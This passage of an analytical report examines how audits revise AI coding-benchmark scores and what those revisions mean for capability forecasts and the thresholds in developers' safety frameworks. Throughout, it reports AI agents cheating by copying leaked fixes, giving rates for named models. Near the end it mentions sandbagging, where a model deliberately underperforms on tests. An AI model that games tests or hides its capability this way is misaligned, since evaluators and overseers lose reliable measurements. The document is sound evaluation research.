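| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8 | 35.6 | −11.2 | −0.46 | Disguised code, Chen, Yang and colleagues |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | SWE-bench Verified | 81.4 | 76.2 | −5.2 | −0.31 | Leaking containers replaced, its developers |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-Bench Pro | 57.5 | 50.6 | −6.9 | −0.28 | Later commits removed, Gupta and colleagues |
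| TRAE | SWE-bench Verified | 78.8 | 77.8 | −1.0 | −0.06 | Tests from an earlier tool, UTBoost |
| Joint leaders | SWE-bench Verified | 79.2 | 78.3 | −0.9 | −0.05 | Adjustment for luck, Xu and colleagues |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3 | 76.1 | −0.3 | −0.01 | Sealed rerun, Jain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0 | 54.5 | +0.5 | +0.02 | Later commits removed, Gupta and colleagues |
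| TRAE | SWE-bench Verified | 78.8 | 83.6 | +4.8 | +0.32 | Seriously faulty tasks dropped, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench | 68.3 | 75.3 | +7.0 | +0.35 | Longer limits and repaired tasks, *Terminal-Bench 2.0* |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.2 | 87.7 | +5.5 | +0.43 | Seriously faulty tasks dropped, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues |
| HAL's general agent, nine models pooled | τ-bench | 30 | 43 | +13 | +0.57 | Missing grades filled in, Liu |
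| GPT-5.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 58.6 | 74.1 | +15.5 | +0.70 | Second opinion from an AI judge, Datacurve |
| TRAE | SWE-bench Verified | 78.8 | 90.3 | +11.5 | +0.92 | All flagged tasks dropped, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues |

Eleven of the 21 scores fell by more than five points, six rose by more than four, and four moved by a point or less.

### One score, four corrections

Four of those rows are corrections to the same leaderboard entry, the coding agent TRAE running a ByteDance model. Its reported score of 78.8% should have been 62.2%, 77.8%, 83.6% or 90.3%, depending on the audit.

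The two audits that lowered the score differ mostly in how thorough they were. UTBoost's extra tests changed a result on only 10 of the 500 tasks, while Yu and colleagues' tests changed one on 251. Across the top 30 entries, the average fall was 0.7 points under UTBoost's tests and 14.6 under Yu and colleagues'. Yu and colleagues found that their tests for 53 tasks were too strict because they required details of the original fix, and corrected them before calculating the 14.6-point fall. If those tasks are not regraded, the average fall is 11.2 points.

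The audits that raised the score did so by dropping faulty tasks, which probably overcorrects. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that the top 30 entries solve 31% of the tasks it flagged as having overly specific tests and 88% of the rest. Their overall average is about 75%, so dropping the flagged tasks would raise it by 13 points. But some failures on those tasks were real. When the same researchers loosened the tests and regraded the failed patches, the median entry gained 45 tasks, or 9 points, and they call even that an upper bound. Loosening sound tests gained only two to six tasks, so easier grading alone doesn't explain most of the 9 points.

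Weak tests can inflate an agent's score while overly strict tests lower it, because the two errors affect different patches. Subtracting 16.6 points from TRAE's score for wrong patches that passed and adding 9 for good patches that failed gives about 71%. This figure is rough because some patches that pass the loosened tests would fail the stronger ones.

The audits also differ in what they count as a correct solution, and better auditing tools won't settle that. One Django task is to change how the program passes a database password to another program. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that isn't a text string, and 25 patches that had previously passed then failed. They consider those patches wrong, but a developer who had read only the request might reasonably have assumed that passwords are text, which would make the new test too strict.

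### What gets audited and published

The table's 21 changes average a fall of 5.6 points, but that figure depends heavily on which cases are included. Without the two largest falls, the average is 3.0 points. One of those two comes from a benchmark with apparently only 16 tasks, and the other from an error in Chen's own harness. Fifteen of the rows come from SWE-bench and related benchmarks, and four are the same entry. The corrected figures also measure different things, since some are disqualified scores and others are sealed scores.

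Auditors tend to look where they already suspect a problem. Shao and colleagues found misleading scores in 67% of the runs they checked on one science benchmark, but in none of the runs they checked from five other sets of tasks. For five of the public benchmarks, they had picked out suspicious runs beforehand, so even the rates between 0% and 67% don't show how common the problem is.

Scale AI's figures need similar care. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed cheating on 24% of the compared SWE-Bench Pro tasks for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Fable 5. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison included only tasks that every model had passed, and a single cheating attempt was enough to count a task as cheating. The models also didn't all have the same access to the web and project history,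 so the recent drop may not come from the models themselves.

Even the 73% would imply a much smaller correction. Fable 5 cheated on 36 of the compared tasks, and Fable 5.1 passed 24 of those. Since Fable 5.1 cheated on only four tasks in total, it solved at least 20 of the 36 without cheating. A similar model could therefore solve between 56% and 67% of the cheated tasks by itself, which is close to what the sealed reruns found.

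Audits that find little to correct attract less attention. *OWE-Bench* (2026) describes a review of all 2,912 runs on an engineering benchmark's leaderboard, covering 14 models. Setting the scores from exploits to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no model's rank. The benchmark's grader runs offline and separately from the agent, which probably helped limit exploits. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers of two coding models removed leaked history from the test containers before the runs and found no significant cheating in the transcripts, though developers have an obvious interest in reporting that about their own models.

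Other audits are inconclusive. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 is better at finding the right file for SWE-bench Verified tasks than for similar tasks from the same projects. The model scored 10 points higher on the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but the margin of error included zero, so the result doesn't support a corrected score.

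Unconfirmed flags from an AI scanner can also overstate a benchmark's problems. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), people often cleared runs that the scanner had flagged but rarely found problems in benchmarks where it had flagged little. A clean scanner result therefore deserves more trust than a high count of unconfirmed flags.

Cursor's 18 runs on SWE-bench Multilingual are a better guide to the typical effect of leaked answers, because Jain published every result. The median fall was 3.7 points, or 0.22 in log-odds, and the middle half of the falls ran from 2.6 to 5.1 points. The runs cover only six models, and ten of the 18 used Opus 4.7 or 4.8. At each model's highest effort setting, the median fall was 4.1 points, or 0.26 in log-odds. The runs are still not a random sample, because Cursor chose a benchmark whose answers were online.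 Most models in Amazon's experiment, which blocked access only to the project history, lost less.

### Why separate corrections don't add up

Two audits often find the same problem, so subtracting both corrections can count it twice. Opus 4.8 scored 87% on SWE-Bench Pro, but copied passes made up 55 points of that, and sealing lowered the score by 14 points to 73%. Subtracting both the 55 and the 14 points would leave 18%, far below the sealed score. A forecaster who has both a sealed score and a score with copied passes disqualified should use the sealed one.

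One error can also hide another. If a hidden test requires an unstated function name, an agent that copies the original fix will pass because the copy contains that name. Once the evaluator blocks copying in a sealed rerun, the agent may write a correct fix under another name and fail, so the rerun counts a grader error as a loss of ability. Repairing the test would restore the pass, even though an audit of the original run would have found no false rejection.

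This is another reason to remove leakage before checking the grader. If nobody has done either, the best option is to use a rough range for each kind of error.

### Ranges for a score nobody has corrected

No study provides such ranges, so the next table gives this report's own estimates. They apply to coding benchmarks built from public projects, and each range is meant to contain the right correction about nine times in ten. A reader can look up the conditions in a launch report or on a leaderboard and choose one row from each group.

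| Group | Condition | Central change in log-odds | Range | Likely direction | Points at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Answers reachable, transcripts not reviewed | −0.25 | −0.9 to 0 | Down | −4 (−18 to 0) |
| Cheating | Answers reachable, cheated passes counted as failures | +0.1 | −0.1 to +0.5 | Up | +2 (−2 to +7) |
| Cheating | Answers sealed, transcripts not reviewed | −0.05 | −0.3 to +0.1 | Down | −1 (−5 to +2) |
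| Cheating | Answers sealed, transcripts reviewed | 0 | −0.1 to +0.1 | Either | 0 (−2 to +2) |
| Grader | Not audited, score below 90% | +0.1 | −0.6 to +0.7 | Unclear, perhaps up | +2 (−11 to +9) |
| Grader | Not audited, score above 90% | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.3 | Down | At 95%: −2 (−11 to +1) |
| Grader | Audited and repaired | −0.05 | −0.3 to +0.1 | Down | −1 (−5 to +2) |
| Source | The model's seller | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.1 | Down | −2 (−7 to +2) |
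| Source | An outside evaluator | +0.05 | −0.1 to +0.3 | Up | +1 (−2 to +4) |

The first row is based on Cursor's less selected results, and its lower end is close to the two large falls on SWE-Bench Pro. The second row corrects upward because scores are usually too low after an evaluator removes disqualified passes. If the evaluator says how many passes it removed, adding back about two thirds of them is better than using this row. For sealed runs that nobody reviewed, the lower end allows for cheating at the highest rate CAISI found, 4.8% of attempts.

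Unaudited graders have the widest range of corrections because audits of SWE-bench Verified differ even on whether scores are too low or too high. The central value is only a slight upward correction, because auditors have searched less for bad work that passes. Above 90%, the correction is downward, because an agent that scores 95% can have lost at most five points to false rejections, while any number of its passes could be wrong. The correction for repaired graders is still slightly downward because maintainers are better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient.

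Sellers can choose the best settings and publish the best run. Correcting for this brings their scores closer to what an outsider would get, and doesn't imply that using a better harness is cheating. Outside evaluators more often report scores that are too low, because they set short time limits or use a harness that doesn't suit the model. Private benchmarks are harder to classify. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing what the test contains or how it was vetted. Nobody outside the company can tell which grader row applies to it.

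The table doesn't cover broken harnesses, as in the two τ-bench cases. Liu found four such errors in two well-maintained leaderboards within a few days, so they may be fairly common. The notes beside a score are worth reading, since HAL now describes its general agent's results as a lower bound but hasn't changed the numbers. Corrections can also contain errors. On a related benchmark, a regrading command misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. A correction that large needs checking before use.

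### A worked example

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 84% on the original SWE-Bench Pro. The agent had web access, nobody reviewed the transcripts, and the developer used the original grader. The log-odds of 84% are 1.66. The central corrections are −0.25 for cheating, +0.1 for the grader and −0.1 for the source. Together they lower the log-odds by 0.25 to 1.41, which is a score of about 80%.

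The central changes can be added because each covers a different kind of error. Adding the extremes would make the range too wide, since the worst cases are unlikely to occur together. If the errors are roughly independent, they are usually combined by squaring the distance from each central value to the end of its range, adding the squares and taking the square root. The lower distances of 0.65, 0.7 and 0.3 combine to 1.0, and the upper distances of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.2 combine to 0.68. Converted back into percentages, the range is 60% to 89%. Random variation in which tasks were chosen hardly widens this range, because the benchmark has 731 tasks.

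If the developer had sealed the containers, reviewed the transcripts and repaired the grader, and the agent had still scored 84%, the central estimate would be 82%. That is only two points higher than before, but the range would narrow to 75–86%.

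## Adjusting forecasting models

Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress need to know how far an error in a score would move their predicted dates. Suppose every measured time horizon is too long by the same factor F, and horizons double every D months. The true trend then reaches any given level later than the measured one by

delay = D × log₂(F)

because log₂(F) is the number of doublings that the error is worth.

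Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. According to Smith, GPT-5.4's horizon rises from 5.7 hours to 13 if cheating counts as success. That is a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which take about four months at the current rate. Estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon differed by a factor of 24 depending on how METR scored cheating, which is 4.6 doublings, or about 16 months. At METR's slower long-run doubling time of 196 days, the same differences would equal nearly eight months and about two and a half years.

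A forecaster who extrapolates a pass rate can convert a log-odds correction into months by dividing its size by the trend's monthly growth in log-odds. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 0.32 a month in log-odds. If answers were reachable and nobody reviewed the transcripts, the central correction of −0.25 sets the trend back by less than a month, and a correction of −0.9 sets it back by less than three.

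These delays are largest for a forecast that starts from the newest model alone. Suppose ten models came out three months apart, their horizons doubled every 3.6 months, and the estimates are accurate except the newest, which is 2.3 times too high. A forecaster who starts from that estimate will expect an eightfold increase about 4.3 months too early, compared with 2.2 months for one who fits a straight line through the logarithms of all ten horizons.

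### Errors that grow over time

An error that grows each year also changes the slope of the trend. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year. If one of those comes from growing score inflation, only 2.3 are real, and the true doubling time is 5.1 months.

The table shows how long each kind of error delays two milestones, starting from the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for the best public models on their new tasks. The last column assumes that 27 hours is correct today. If inflation has already raised that figure, the delay is longer.

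| Milestone | Months at the measured trend | Months if every horizon is 2.3 times too long | Months if one doubling a year is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9.5 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 | 27 | 32 |

The fixed error delays both milestones by about four months. The growing error delays the nearer one by four months and the further one by more than nine.

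Inflation can grow that fast on a benchmark whose answers models can find. On SWE-bench Multilingual, leakage accounted for about 60% of the apparent progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. METR's series is less exposed to inflation because METR counts detected cheating as failure. But if models cheat more each year on tasks they could have solved honestly, that rule makes measured progress slower than real progress. If the rule hid one real doubling a year, the true doubling time would be 2.8 months.

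Errors in task lengths also affect the slope. In its work on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that they had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, correcting them reduced the horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 38 minutes. The reduction equals about two months of progress for a forecast that starts from Opus 4.6, and it makes the recent trend less steep.

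### Building the error into the fit

A forecaster can use a statistical model that gives each score its own error term, with an average and a spread, instead of choosing a single corrected value. The forecaster subtracts the average from the score and uses the spread to decide how much the score should count.

The usual weight for a score is 1/(τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of true horizons around the trend and s is the standard deviation of the score's error. If τ is half a doubling, an audited score with s of half a doubling gets a weight of 2, and an unaudited one with s of 1.2 doublings gets about 0.6, less than a third as much.

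When the unaudited scores belong mostly to the newest models, down-weighting them makes the fit rely more on older models. If progress has recently sped up, the forecast will then predict progress that is too slow. Weighting also can't remove an error that all the scores share. If METR's human completion times are all too long, for example, testing more models won't correct the error. In a simulation, the forecaster should draw that error once per run and apply it to every model, because separate draws for each model would mostly cancel out.

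METR's adjustment for task lengths, which uses a method called SIMEX (simulation extrapolation), shows how to estimate the effect of noise without knowing the true values. METR first estimated how noisy the lengths were, using tasks that several people had completed and tasks with both an expert's estimate and a measured time. It then added more random noise, refitted the horizons on 200 altered datasets at each noise level, and found that Opus 4.6's horizon usually rose as the noise increased. Finally, it extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise.

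The backward step extrapolates beyond the data, and METR warns against taking the result too literally. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. But the adjustment brought the estimates from different curve-fitting methods closer together. Four methods gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, which suggests that noise had caused some of the earlier differences between them.

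Some evaluations establish only a lower limit, which statisticians call a censored observation. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, for example, was probably above 11 hours, but nobody knows by how much. The fit assigns low probability to values below the limit and uses data from other models to estimate how far above it the horizon lies. Leaving such models out would make the fitted trend too slow, because the strongest models are the most likely to exceed what a test can measure.

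METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol partly by the long-term trend, so forecasters shouldn't count that judgment as further evidence for the trend. They should also account for models missing from METR's list. When METR updated the list in May 2026, it had no time horizon for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Estimating ability from many benchmarks

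One faulty benchmark matters less if the forecast uses dozens. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a single ability for each model from its scores on several tests. Their formula is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(A − B)))

where A is the model's ability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and k determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when A equals B. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach, and Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected scores on each benchmark.

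In log-odds the formula becomes k(A − B), which makes it easier to see which errors distort a model's estimated ability. If leaks add the same amount to every model's log-odds, the benchmark looks easier, and B falls. If the inflation rises steadily with ability, the benchmark looks better at separating models, and k rises. In both cases the estimated abilities change little as long as most other benchmarks are sound. An error that inflates only one model's score raises that model's estimated ability, though less if it has many other scores. The worst case is inflation that grows on most benchmarks at once, because estimated abilities then rise as they would with real progress.

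A score far from the formula's prediction can be a reason to audit it. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues treat results like this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more heavily for code. Memorized or leaked answers could also produce such a gap, so the gap alone doesn't justify a correction.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones effectively doubles its weight. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual all use public bugs with public fixes, so an index that includes all three counts this shared weakness three times. Forecasters can reduce the problem by limiting their combined weight.

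Broken tasks can also stop scores from reaching 100%, which the basic formula ignores. If no agent can pass a share d of the tasks, forecasters should multiply the predicted score by 1 − d. For example, if 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were impossible, the rise in the best score from 74.9% to 80.9% would be a rise from 89% to 96% of the tasks that agents could pass. In log-odds, that is a gain of 1.15 instead of 0.35, so a forecaster who ignored the ceiling would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

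But Opus 5 later scored 97.0%, so at most 3% of the tasks can be impossible, and the gain is no more than 0.39. Assuming too low a ceiling would greatly exaggerate progress. It is safer to estimate the ceiling with a wide margin, or to drop the benchmark for models close to the ceiling.

### Predicting time horizons from an index

Ho and colleagues also used their abilities to predict METR's time horizons:

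horizon in minutes = e^(3.69A − 4.58)

The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the average horizon for every model. For GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours, between METR's original estimate of 2.3 hours and its January 2026 estimate of 3.6. The leading models' abilities rose by 0.55 units a year, which implies that the horizon doubles about every four months.

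Predictions for newer models were less accurate. The news aggregator Aigazine reports that Epoch AI's index implied horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Opus 4.5. METR's March 2026 estimates were 3.7, 5.9 and 4.9 hours respectively. Gemini 3 Pro therefore ranked first of the three on the index but last in METR's tests. The largest proportional error, for Opus 4.5, equals about three months of progress at the current rate.

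Two predictions of the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview differed by even more. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) estimated about 16 hours from developers' published scores, though different curves gave 7.7 to 27.1 hours. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI used Anthropic's internal version of the index and got 40.3 hours. The two predictions are almost five months of progress apart.

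The two predictions disagreed even though both came from curves that closely fitted earlier models, explaining about 98% of the variation in one case and over 99% in the other. A close fit to past models is therefore weak evidence that a curve will hold for a stronger one. METR's tests couldn't settle the disagreement, because METR considers its suite unreliable above 16 hours.

### Keeping every version of the data

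Economists face a similar problem with official statistics, which agencies often revise for years. They call each published version of a series a vintage and the collection of all vintages a real-time data set, as *Testing for News and Noise in Non-Stationary Time Series* explains. A forecaster can use old vintages to test a method on the numbers available at the time. Testing on corrected numbers would make the method look better than it was.

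Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, studied revisions to US gross national product, a measure of the country's total output. The revisions were large. When the preliminary estimate showed no growth in a quarter, one could be only 80% confident that the final annual rate would be between −2.8% and +2.8%. They asked whether users could have predicted any part of these revisions, and distinguished two possibilities:

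- **Noise.** The first figure equals the final one plus a random mistake. Unusually high first figures then tend to fall, so users can predict part of the revision. The figures also become less variable as the agency removes its mistakes.
- **News.** The first figure is already the best forecast from the available data. The revision reflects only new information, so nothing known at the time predicts it. The final figures are more variable than the first ones, because a good forecast is smoother than the thing it forecasts.

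The preliminary estimate, interest rates and stock prices did not help predict the total revision to the output figures, so users had no reason to adjust the agency's figures.

Some corrections to benchmark scores are predictable from the test conditions, because a developer publishing a launch score isn't trying to predict what an auditor would find. For example, scores usually fall when an evaluator seals a leaking container. Donahue cites earlier research on 180 pairs of scores, in which AI companies over-reported their results by an average of 1.1 percentage points. A forecaster should correct for these patterns in advance. When there is no evidence about the direction of a correction, the forecaster should widen the range without moving the central estimate.

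METR's estimates allow a small version of Mankiw and Shapiro's test. The table shows three vintages of the same horizons, in minutes. METR (2026) published the first two columns together in January, and the third comes from data that Donahue downloaded after METR's March correction.

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 120 |
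| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 203 |
| Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 293 |

METR's January table gives original and revised estimates for seven models. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the original estimate and the change is +0.85. The correlation would be negative if the revisions removed noise from the original estimates, because high estimates would tend to fall, and roughly zero if they added new information. The positive correlation comes almost entirely from two versions of GPT-4, whose estimates fell. Among the five newer models, it is 0.13.

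METR's new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which changes what the horizon measures. Mankiw and Shapiro used consistently defined series to exclude changes of definition. For the same reason, a forecaster shouldn't treat the difference between METR's two suites as a typical measurement error.

METR keeps both suites' results online, along with a dated log of updates, its code and its raw data. But the January and March estimates are both labeled "Time Horizon 1.1", so the version number alone doesn't identify which estimate a forecaster used. A forecaster's records should also include the retrieval date, the harness, the rule for scoring cheating and any audit. New values should go in new rows, because overwriting the old ones makes it impossible to measure revisions later.

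The way an index is calculated can also change between releases. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it calculated the model's index value from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used previously. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that earlier models' values also changed slightly, so the formula for converting index values to time horizons needed refitting. Applying the old formula to the new values would have introduced an error that was in neither dataset.

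Publishers can help forecasters by rescoring old models after a correction, so that forecasters can calculate a trend from the corrected scores alone. Epoch AI did this for some notable models when it repaired FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

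### How revisions enter published forecasts

Revised scores have already contributed to large changes in published forecasts. The AI Futures Project predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1. The project also added new models and shortened its estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

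Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. On a simple exponential trend, that removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. The shorter doubling time has a larger effect on distant milestones. A milestone eight doublings away would arrive a year earlier. The project's model is more complicated than this, so these figures are only rough estimates of each effect.

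METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it changed its task suite. Part of that drop came from measuring old models differently rather than from new models improving faster. A forecaster can separate the two effects by running the forecasting model three times: with the old data, with the revised estimates for the same AI models, and with the new AI models added. Readers would then know how much of the shift in the forecast date comes from the revised estimates.

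Forecasts also need to state whether they concern a model's ability or the number an evaluator will publish. For instance, Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour METR horizon by the end of 2026 had 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Assuming a lognormal distribution, its 95% range would span a factor of about 10, compared with a factor of 12 for METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone.

Cotra's range wasn't necessarily too narrow. METR's interval shows how much its estimate might change with a different set of tasks, and its next published figure will probably use many of the same tasks. But a forecast of what AI will be able to do has to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so its range should be wider than the range for METR's next figure.

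### When a question depends on a score that changes

Forecasting questions often depend on benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that about half of AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey was about performance on benchmarks related to AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that forecasts METR's time horizon. Question writers have to decide what happens if the publisher revises its scores.

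Manifold, a site where users bet on forecasts, has a question titled *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* It uses the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has changed its method. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person resolving the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. Most of the possible answers are bands five points wide. Donahue found a gap of about 6 to 11 points between indexes built from developers' scores and those built from outside evaluators' scores, so a change of data source could move the answer by one or two bands.

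A new task suite counts for Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* if it is a clear successor with tasks of comparable difficulty at each length. People could disagree about whether a suite qualifies. The new tasks in METR's January revision may not have met that condition, and the revision cut the doubling time for models since 2023 by about a month. The answers are mostly half-month bands, so a similar revision would move the result by about two bands.

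A third question, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, may resolve as "N/A" if METR's new estimates aren't comparable with those from mid-2025. This avoids an arbitrary answer but makes the market price harder to interpret. METR is most likely to replace its task suite if models improve so fast that they outgrow it, and the question might then be voided, so the price could understate the chance of very rapid progress. Respondents to an informal poll of METR staff, quoted in the comments, gave an average 68% chance of a horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026, on the similar condition that METR still reported a comparable measure.

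The timing of even a small correction can change how a forecasting question resolves. METR added Opus 4.6 to its list on February 20, with a first estimate of 14.5 hours according to Aigazine, and corrected the estimate to 12 hours on March 3. A question on whether any model would exceed 13 hours by the end of February would have resolved "yes", but the corrected figure published days later would have supported "no".

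Question writers could avoid most of these disputes by naming the benchmark version, the rule for scoring cheating and the exact date of the score. They could also wait about 90 days for corrections before resolving the question. For important benchmarks, asking about both the first published score and that score as it stands a year later would be useful. The difference between the forecasts would show how large a revision people expect, which nobody currently measures.

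### How much the long-run trend settles

One objection is that progress has been so fast that no plausible correction matters. METR (2026) argues, in a January note on the limits of time horizons, that the slope of the long-run trend is more important than any one model's horizon. Changing GPT-2's 2019 horizon from half a second to three seconds makes little difference to that slope. ErnestScribbler's changes to the human completion times also moved the doubling time by less than 10%.

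How well this holds depends on the period a forecaster uses. The next table compares growth from GPT-2's three seconds to the current 27 hours with two years of growth at the current rate. It uses only the first and last points, so it shows more sensitivity than a line fitted through many models would.

| Period | Measured doubling time (months) | If the latest horizon is 2.3 times too long | If it is 24 times too long |
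|---|---|---|---|
| Since GPT-2 (93 months) | 6.2 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Last 24 months | 3.6 | 4.4 | 11.5 |

A 2.3-fold error barely affects the long-run rate, and even a 24-fold error leaves rapid exponential growth. The objection therefore works well against the claim that cheating or faulty tasks explain most of the progress since 2019. It is much weaker for forecasts that use only the last two years of data, as many now do because progress seems to have accelerated.

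The evidence for that acceleration is more vulnerable to errors than the evidence for growth. According to METR's note, Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Using many benchmarks doesn't fully solve this problem. On simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method for detecting a doubling in the rate of progress raised false alarms in 38% of cases where the rate hadn't changed. It also took longer to detect real accelerations when the scores were noisier.

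Ho and colleagues found a faster rate in real data from about April 2024, when growth in ability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's time horizons show a similar change, so an error in one dataset is a less likely explanation. But both measures could share a bias if developers increasingly train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks use. Comparing old and new models on new, unpublished tasks would be a better test of whether the speedup is real than adding more scores from the same public benchmarks.

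For forecasts of fully automated coding, other assumptions can matter more than any score correction. According to METR's note, one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how the difficulty of each successive doubling changes, can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050. A delay of four or even 16 months is small compared with that range. It matters much more in a forecast of the next year or two, where it could move a milestone from before a decision to after it.

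## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A developer with a finished model has to choose its safeguards using the evidence available, whereas a forecaster can wait for a corrected score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for choosing safeguards. The capability thresholds in these frameworks describe what a model can do, and test scores are only part of the evidence about whether a model has reached one.

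### From scores to thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold needs them even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI uses tests to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it still applied these thresholds in September.

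The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It gave up preset tests in October 2024 because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

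Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. When it introduced the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it runs early-warning tests, then assesses the model's capabilities more broadly and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas.

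The distance between a benchmark score and a threshold is especially large for AI research, as these definitions show.

| Threshold | When a model or developer reaches it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months |
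| Anthropic | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

Anthropic has declared its research threshold met without a test result above a set cutoff. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of November 10 that bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it believed this model had not met the threshold but called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because, under the policy, an expected doubling in the speed of progress counts as well as an observed one.

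Correcting one model's score would barely affect a decision like that, but an error that grows from model to model could. The policy defines doubling as making two years' worth of earlier progress in one year, so inflation that adds to each year's measured gain would make the threshold look closer than it is. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its historical rate on clearly defined tasks. The policy covers overall capabilities, not just such tasks, but when an estimate is this close to two, even a small error could put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

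### Margins, elicitation and outside review

Anthropic once required a sixfold safety margin between current models and a capability threshold. It dropped the number in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Its policy now has no numerical margin, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. Google DeepMind gets some margin by applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

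OpenAI's framework covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than in real use. OpenAI plans either to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model could have scored. This corrects the score upward, whereas an audit for cheating would suggest discounting it.

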